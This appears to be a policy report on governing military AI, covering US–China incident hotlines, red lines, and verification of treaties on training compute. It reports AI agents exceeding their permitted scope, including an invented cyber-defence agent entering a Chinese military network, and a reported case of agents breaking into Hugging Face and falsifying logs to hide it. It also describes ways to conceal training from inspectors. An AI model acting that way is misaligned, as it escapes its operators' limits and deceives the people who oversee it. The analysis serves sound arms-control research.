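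A complete ban on AI in early warning could do harm, although it would be simpler, because faster detection might give leaders more time to think and recognise a false alarm. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, accepts that AI could help identify threats more accurately but warns that its speed could leave people less time to calm a crisis. Horowitz adds that after early failures, armed forces may trust a system too little even once it has become reliable, and so ignore help that could prevent an accident.

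Governments could also test models before letting them advise nuclear planners. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly, changing the order of the options and varying the country that the model advises. Consistency would not by itself make a model safe, since in their tests Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Governments could also train the officers who use the software to understand its limits, which would make them less likely to trust it blindly, and could do so without waiting for a rival to agree.

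If Horowitz is right about second-strike confidence, rivals could do more to keep humans in control of nuclear launches by leaving each other's retaliatory forces secure than by promising not to automate launch. For example, they could limit the use of AI to find missile submarines and mobile launchers. But they would be giving up a potentially enormous military advantage, and the limits would be hard to verify because the same sensors and software are also used to find submarines that don't carry nuclear missiles.

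## Hotlines, incident notification and other confidence-building measures

Rivals that refuse limits on military AI still accept confidence-building measures, mainly because these don't require them to give up any capability. Washington and Beijing, for example, can set up a hotline and keep all their weapons and sensors. War on the Rocks points out that the AI incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 has no verification. However, a state that has given up no capability has little to gain by cheating.

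Rivals also fear stumbling into a war that neither chose. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes how military AI could make this more likely. Armed forces that fear falling behind may cut testing short, and their rivals may then do the same. An autonomous boat ordered to defend a territorial claim may keep following its programming after the situation has changed, whereas a human captain can follow the same order without starting a war. AI has become much better at interpreting broad instructions since 2021, though it still sometimes goes beyond them.

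These measures have a drawback for a state that wants its rival to fear a collision, as in the game of Chicken. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and Chinese officials have long worried that safety rules would encourage more patrols by making them less risky.

### What the Cold War measures did

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to reach John F. Kennedy in translation. The hotline set up in 1963 carried typed messages, which arrived much faster and still gave leaders time to choose their words. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet but could not know why the aircraft had taken off, so President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain. He revealed no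 secret, because the Soviet Union could already see the aircraft.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships, which had often harassed each other at close range. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the USS Walker on two successive days. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required them to signal before certain manoeuvres. The two navies met every year to review incidents. Neither had to give up a ship or stay out of any part of the high seas. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in 1988, after the Americans entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

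In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as those of missile tests, so they know the equipment and each other before a crisis begins. The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning reached Moscow, but emails stolen by Russian hackers were already public.

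A notice can also get lost inside the government that receives it. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile from an American submarine, and Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear strike.

The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, failed more seriously. It grew out of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, and its European and North American members exchange information about their armed forces, announce large exercises and can ask one another to explain unusual military activity. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia about the troops gathering on Ukraine's borders and got no answer. Russia invaded less than two weeks later, and in 2023 it stopped sharing information about its forces. The document could not deter an attack that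 Moscow had decided on. But War on the Rocks argues that a departure from agreed behaviour can itself be an early warning, and Russia's silence in 2022 fits that argument.

### The US–China AI channel

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them in May 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed in New York on a regular dialogue and an "incident line". Bessent said the next step would be to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

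The White House announced the dialogue and the channel five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, and China confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. Neither government said whether an "incident" could involve the other country's armed forces. Bessent and He, who lead the talks, are economic officials.

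The two governments have since made little visible progress on the details. On 10 November, Bessent said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

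The hardest detail to settle may be which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel could be used every week under Triolo's threshold but might go unused until a disaster under Chan's. The Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed further questions for the talks, including how quickly a government must report and what should happen if it doesn't.

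The armed forces have their own, older contacts. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Rivals can evidently discuss how their warships behave when they meet, even though they would never agree to give them up.

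### An autonomous agent in a military network

Suppose an American AI agent for cyber-defence is chasing hackers who broke into a Pentagon contractor. Its operators told it to protect the contractor's computers, but it follows the hackers through a rented server in a third country and into a Chinese military supply network that also carries messages for a missile brigade. The times below are invented.

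| Minutes | Event | What a working channel could change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the Chinese network | Nothing, because neither government knows |
| 4 | Chinese security software detects an intruder and isolates two servers | Nothing yet |
| 10 | The software traces the intruder to the rented server and begins attacking it | Nothing, unless both sides had agreed to keep such responses under human control |
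| 25 | Chinese officers suspect the United States | China can ask whether an American system is involved |
| 40 | American operators find that the agent has left its permitted area | The United States can report the accident and promise to stop the agent at a stated time |
| 60 | A Chinese commander considers a counterattack and a higher alert for the missile brigade | The commander has a reason to wait and a promise to check |

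Detection is the easiest step for China but may be the hardest for the United States, because its operators believe the agent is doing its job. The agent's records may also be unreliable. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. When another OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between governments does not help if a company or military unit has not reported the accident to its own government. Triolo therefore thinks both countries must first require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

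To attribute the intrusion, China must work out whose agent it is and whether anyone ordered the attack. The rented server may hide the agent's origin for days. Intent is harder to establish, because a lost agent and a spy's agent may do the same things in the first hour. By sending a notice, the United States would admit that the agent was its own, which would settle the first question at once. China could judge intent only from the Americans' word and what the agent did next.

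The first message could be short, giving the time the agent entered, the internet addresses it was using, the minute at which it would stop, and a statement that nobody had authorised the intrusion. But a duty officer can send this quickly only with authority to do so before the full facts are known. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced AI while governments handle the crises. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could find the relevant engineer as well as the relevant general.

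China does not need to wait for a message before defending itself, and it could cut off the whole supply network immediately. The channel might delay the counterattack and the higher alert, which American forces could misread in turn. The channel could not recover data that the agent had already copied, or interrupt two automated defences that attacked each other within seconds.

The channel also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States discovered a Chinese balloon over its territory, Chinese officials refused to take calls from American officials. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Chinese officials will not talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. In the invented case, a Chinese commander might have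 to decide about the missile brigade before anyone in Beijing was allowed to answer the phone.

### Red lines, definitions and markings

Some of the most detailed proposals for such cases come from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. Its participants, scholars and other experts, can explore ideas without committing their governments. They had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

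In September 2026 two participants published recommendations, which The Straits Times summarises. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own and against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

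A red line of this kind goes further than a hotline because it restricts what a state's software may do. Each country could still attack the other's networks and would lose only the speed of letting a machine decide. That speed matters little for an attack that commanders plan months ahead, but more for automatic defence. Outsiders could not verify compliance, but the rule would still give American operators a reason to build a stop into their agent, the only remedy for the exchange at minute 10.

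Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Suppose that, a month earlier, an American officer had given the agent general permission to pursue intruders. The United States might call that human control, while China might expect a person to approve each new network. The two countries could then disagree about whether the agent had broken a rule.

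In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler want working-level experts to decide what the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and to extend the talks to conventional weapons. Their examples of possible accidents are an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target and an autonomous drone ship that collides with another country's. If each side explained beforehand how it meant to use such systems, the other could more easily recognise an accident.

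The 2021 CNAS study suggested standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. At sea, these could include marking autonomous vessels with agreed lights or a radio signal. A captain who noticed the marking would know that the vessel might not answer a call or react as a crewed ship would, and could keep farther away. But the marking would also reveal which vessels had nobody on board to resist capture. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. Navies would therefore probably switch the markings off in wartime, and perhaps in a crisis, when captains need them most.

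Marking would work much less well in computer networks. An agent that identified itself as American military software would be easy to block, so no intelligence agency would label its tools. A state could give an unlabelled agent a hidden code and reveal the code only after an accident. This would help prove whose agent it was, though not what its operators had intended.

### Why a rival might doubt a notice

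A government that receives notice of an accident has to consider that the notice may be a lie. Suppose China initially thinks there is an even chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It expects the United States to report 90% of accidents and to stop the agent on time whenever it reports one. It also expects an American attacker to send a false notice 30% of the time, and to follow it with a real withdrawal 10% of the time. These invented figures give the following results.

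| What China observes | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| An intrusion, before any notice could arrive | 50% |
| A notice of an accident | 25% |
| A notice, and the agent stops at the promised time | 10% |
| No notice, although the channel is working | 88% |

The notice is far more convincing when it comes with a promise that China can verify. If attackers sent false notices as often as others reported real accidents, the notice alone would leave the chance at 50%. The last row shows that having a channel also creates a danger. Once China expects to hear about accidents, it may treat silence as evidence of an attack, even if the American operators just haven't noticed that their agent is missing. A message saying only that the United States is investigating would help, provided that China asked first.

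Notices can also expose weaknesses. If the United States reported the accident, it would reveal that its agent could escape its limits and might be lured into a trap. A Chinese inquiry about the intruder would reveal that China had detected it, and American intelligence could then work out which of its other tools China had missed. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. They could agree to leave out how the agent got in and how the other side found it, since neither detail is needed to stop the agent.

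A state could also attack on purpose and call it an accident. Stokes and Remler acknowledge that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. But a state can deny responsibility even without a hotline, and a notice at least commits it to an account that investigators can check later. The greater risk is that a false notice gives the attacker an extra hour. China could reduce this risk by closing its network immediately and delaying only its counterattack.

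The two governments could make the excuse less attractive by agreeing that a state is responsible for what its systems do, even if nobody ordered it. Bessent applied that principle to companies when he said the Hugging Face break-in was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". Governments would probably resist a formal duty to pay for the damage, because it would give them a reason to keep real accidents quiet. A weaker rule, requiring the notifying state to stop the system and later explain the failure, would leave governments with more reason to call.

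## A treaty modelled on nuclear arms control

A hotline lets a government explain an AI accident after it happens, while a binding treaty could give rivals warning before anyone finished building a dangerous system, or ban the system altogether. Many proposals for such a treaty draw on nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. But nuclear treaties differ in what they limit and whom they bind, so a "nuclear-style" treaty on AI could mean several things.

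### Three kinds of nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations to bombs.

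An AI version would have to control the most advanced chips, because the software has already spread too widely. Hatz describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits broadly, and jointly withhold chips from countries that stayed outside. Krawec (2026) goes through the IAEA's verification methods one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* to see what inspectors of AI could borrow. But the treaty would mainly restrain countries that do not yet have advanced AI. If the United States and China were both founding members, it would do little to stop them from racing each other.

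New START limited how many weapons two rivals could deploy. An AI version might limit the computing power of the United States and China by capping how many advanced chips each owns. The caps would be hard to set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count that attributes about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. Even if the count misses many Chinese chips, an equal cap that the United States could accept would let China expand its stock several times over, while a cap that froze the present ratio would keep China behind the United States.

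The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans an activity, the testing of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water, which spares everyone the radioactive fallout. The closest AI equivalent is a ban on very large training runs. Researchers measure a run's size by the number of operations (additions and multiplications) that the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set such a limit, and the highest limits were a thousand times the lowest.

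| Nuclear treaty | What an AI version would limit | Who would have to join | What they would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Access to the most advanced chips | Countries that make the chips and countries that want them | Chips and AI services for those that accept monitoring |
| New START (2010) | Numbers of chips or the size of clusters | The United States and China | A ceiling on the rival's computing power |
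| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Training runs above a threshold | Every country able to carry out such a run | Protection from dangerous AI that others might build |

All of these would limit military AI only indirectly, by restricting the computing power behind the most capable general models, which armed forces also use.

### Declaring large training runs

Daley examines a less ambitious treaty, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain number of operations, and could carry it out only under monitoring. Both could keep building AI, but each would get warning of what the other was building. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful.

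Computing power is a natural thing to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that advanced AI requires it and that large-scale development is detectable. By then, the computing power used for training had doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the level above which Joe Biden's 2023 order briefly required American developers to report. A Chinese company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips, each as fast as NVIDIA's H100. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, the run will take a little under six months. Monitoring might work like this:

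1. The company declares the run to a technical secretariat that the two governments control jointly.
2. The secretariat checks an inventory of chips, to confirm that the cluster has 50,000 and that none are missing from other sites.
3. Meters record the cluster's power use, which should be about 50 megawatts during the run. If it stays that high after the declared run ends, the chips are probably doing something else.
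4. The operator keeps tamper-evident records of the work, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
5. The chips produce signed statements about what they have run, a technique called hardware attestation. The statements need not reveal the model itself.
6. If the evidence does not match, the secretariat asks for "managed access", a visit during which the host can shield unrelated secrets.

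The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. Daley suggests consequences that escalate in steps, from closer inspection to the loss of access to the other side's market. The threat of losing that market would give the treaty a strength of the civilian vehicle rules, under which a company that commits a breach loses its customers.

The bargain makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that is behind would welcome warning of its rival's next model, but one that expects its lead to be decisive has little reason to join, because it would be giving away part of its advantage. Daley assumes that both sides want the warning and does not try to prove it.

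### What researchers have tested

Engineers have made quick progress on working out what a chip is doing from its electricity supply. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 ordinary recordings and 680 in which the operator tried to disguise the work. Its software distinguished training from other uses with 97% accuracy on types of model that were new to it. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for one kind of disguised training, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

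Kimpson (2026) tried the reverse approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The software recorded what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. On one NVIDIA H200 chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors monitoring the whole 50,000-chip cluster would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips.

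The method depends on a trustworthy baseline. If inspectors forgot to record the chip while it was idle, the alarm sounded almost constantly during idle periods, which at least revealed the mistake. Contaminating the baseline with training was worse, because the detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The experiment was also limited to a tiny model, with 168 million parameters.

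Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation an operator could fit within a believable electricity bill. An operator can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, claim that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the hidden work can be as large as:

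h × (r₁ − r₀) / c

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest amounts of energy that a declared operation might plausibly need.
- c is the least energy that a hidden operation needs.

Suppose the declared work uses half the machine's capacity, each declared operation needs between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and each hidden operation needs 0.5. The operator could then hide work equal to 40% of the machine's total capacity. If inspectors repeated some of the declared work and narrowed the range to between 1.0 and 1.05, the operator could hide only 5%.

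Kimpson and colleagues measured real A100 chips and found a similar pattern. Power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also constructed a cheating schedule that hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If that held for the 50,000-chip cluster, its owner could still hide about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, more than 40% of the threshold.

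*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record all traffic entering or leaving a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspecting side would keep only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and demand that the operator submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other receives, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The device has not been built. It would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building, but would not detect the work itself.

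Checking the original data means running the computation again. AI chips do many calculations in parallel and round the results, so two runs of the same computation can differ slightly, and a cheater can blame a discrepancy on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes recording enough extra information for a rerun to match exactly, so that the check either passes or fails. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines reruns with recorded traffic in a system meant for existing data centres. Each side would repeat the work on computers it trusts, and the two would compare results.

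Hardware attestation would be more convenient, because the chips themselves would provide the information. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the most relevant version, on NVIDIA's H100, did not yet work across several chips, whereas the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. An article in Lawfare gives a more hopeful assessment of whether cryptography will let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without giving up secrets. However, the experiments so far have mostly involved individual chips, and a government determined to cheat would have its own chip engineers to look for ways around the checks.

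### Where a computing threshold fails

These methods work only on clusters that inspectors know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container.

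The table shows how long hidden clusters would need for runs of two sizes, again at 40% of top speed.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | How easy it is to find | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Very hard | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Usually possible, unless the owner hides it | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible | 3 days | 29 days |

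A cheater would need either a large cluster or a long time to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ in a month. About a million existing chips may have no traceable owner, so someone could hide a cluster of this size. New chips would be easier to track because very few factories can make them.

A cheater could also split a training run, for example among four companies in different countries. Each could carry out a quarter of the 3 × 10²⁶ operations, staying below the threshold, and they could then combine their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a ban would push developers towards spreading out their training like this. Inspectors might see all four runs without realising that they belonged together.

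Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed computing threshold too high. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more companies and smaller clusters under the treaty. Scher (2026) therefore argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. Inspectors would then have to monitor research ideas, which are much easier to hide than a 50-megawatt building.

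Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on a narrow task or letting it reason for longer before it answers. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training. Limits on training don't cover longer reasoning, which uses computing power only when the model is answering a question.

The most serious gap for military AI is that many weapons need very little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of data. A drone's vision model with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion image fragments, would need 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 17 million times less than the threshold. A single H100 could do that in about four hours. A treaty on large training runs would therefore leave out most autonomous weapons. It would also leave armies free to use existing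 models, as American forces did with Maven in Iran. The treaty might still give warning of a general model that could break into military networks or help to track submarines, where both the danger and the possible advantage are much greater.

### Three inspections or seven

Even good monitoring may not satisfy the governments that rely on it. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty,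 and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

An invented example shows why experts could not have settled the dispute. Suppose five of a year's suspicious tremors are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which tremors to visit. The table gives their chance of catching at least one test.

| Suspicious tremors in a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
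|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

Better seismographs help more here than four extra inspections, because they would rule out more of the tremors. But no calculation can determine whether a 60% chance of detection is enough. Opponents of the ban also warned that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, and each side in the American debate chose the assumptions that suited it.

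Daley expects a similar argument over AI to escalate. Suppose China worries about what detailed power readings reveal, such as how often its best laboratory starts a new experiment, so it offers weekly totals instead. These would hide the short bursts of training that Kimpson's detector caught, and American opponents of the treaty would say so. To win their votes, the White House would demand continuous readings and more visits, which would make China more worried about spying than it was at the start.

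Better AI software would find more violations in the same records, but it would also extract more secrets from them. This can make an agreement harder to reach, because China would have to consider what American models might infer years later from data it handed over today.

Daley suggests several ways to slow the process down. Designers should make monitoring "filterable", so that the inspected country can verify what the equipment collected and what it passed on. Independent teams should test ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand, which would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Rivals can also run tests together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used many of the group's ideas. AI changes too quickly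 for a project of that length, and governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept, whatever the tests showed.

### The case for trying

An AI system that escaped its developers' control, or helped terrorists make a biological weapon, would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals. This shared danger is one reason Fujimoto and Benz take nuclear arms control as their guide. Another is that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers verifying each other's promises. But governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, whereas they all accepted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city.

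A treaty on very large training runs could also start with few members, because the United States and China lead in AI and the supply of chips depends on a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC is in Taiwan, which China claims, and the other firms are in the United States or countries friendly to it. This makes it easier for the United States to track chips, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that the treaty would entrench American control.

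Hostile states can still reach an agreement. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense. The Soviet Union was also violating an earlier treaty at the time by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. That dispute was not resolved until 1989, two years after the two sides signed the INF Treaty. Each side could sign without trusting the other, as long as it believed the other would benefit from the deal.

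Finally, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues suggest in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that states have a limited period to set rules before their armed forces come to depend on autonomous systems. That period may already be over for targeting software such as Maven. But no army depends yet on models that haven't been trained, so a limit on future training would take away less than a ban on Maven, though states would still be giving up an unknown advantage.

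### Objections to the nuclear analogy

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) calls approaches based on nuclear analogies "deeply flawed". She expects the rules for military and intelligence AI to develop as they have for hostile cyber operations, with small groups of like-minded states setting their own standards and using spying, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals that misuse the technology. Events since then have mostly matched this forecast. The members of NATO and of AUKUS have made much more progress in cooperating within their groups than the countries meeting in Geneva.

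Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not rebut Deeks's doubt that anyone can copy the treaties.

AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three differences. Private companies are developing AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need bulky equipment. AI may also change substantially during a single negotiation, while nuclear weapons evolved over decades. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for arms control, and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. A treaty on computing power would partly avoid the problem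 that AI is digital, because chips and power stations are physical.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should hold talks with China but not sign any agreement. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the 1922 naval treaty, after the other navies had spent years designing their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street thinks an AI treaty could fail in either way, because nothing in AI can be counted as navies counted tonnage.

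Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty openly and had to give two years' notice, so its rivals had time to start building. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far more dangerous because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The history R Street cites is therefore a better argument against unverifiable promises than against every treaty. Computing power is somewhat like warship tonnage, since inspectors can count chips. But it is a less reliable measure of capability, because a better algorithm can make one cluster worth several others, whereas two battleships of the same weight were roughly comparable.

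Dodge (2026) argues more broadly in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States obeys its treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when inconvenient, and that negotiations do not improve relations between hostile states. The Soviet violations support the first claim. Egel and Vaynman answer that a treaty can be worth keeping even when the other side cheats, if it still provides information. Flights under the Open Skies Treaty helped the United States follow Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, despite doubts about Russia's compliance. Their argument applies only to treaties that provide such access.

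The lack of parity may be the hardest objection to answer. Nuclear rivals could accept equal limits because each could destroy the other many times over, so a few extra warheads changed little. Nobody knows what an equivalent balance in AI would look like. Egel and Vaynman think states can agree to unequal terms if each gets something it values. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan resented that ratio, which was one reason it later left the treaty.

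### The end of New START

The nuclear model is itself in trouble. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear weapons for the first time in more than 50 years. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they still kept to the limits on warheads and launchers. Fear of a response may have kept them within those limits for almost six years without inspectors, though outsiders had less and less evidence that either side was telling the truth.

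Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not accept and said that a new treaty should include China. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included too. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has little reason to accept a cap before it catches up.

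Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

New START ended because relations collapsed and a third power was growing, not because inspectors lacked the tools to count warheads. An AI treaty would face the same political problems with weaker tools for verification. China is behind in AI chips, as it is in warheads, and may refuse a limit on them for the same reason. If a third country caught up, the United States and China might each see their deal as out of date.

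### When rivals sign

Deeks allows that an international crisis could make agreement easier. Hatz describes a precedent in the years after the first atomic bombs, when governments seriously discussed giving up control of the technology to an international body. The United States formally proposed this in the Baruch Plan in 1946. The shock of the bomb had made such a radical proposal respectable, but the Soviet Union, which was behind, rejected it because it thought the Americans were trying to preserve their lead.

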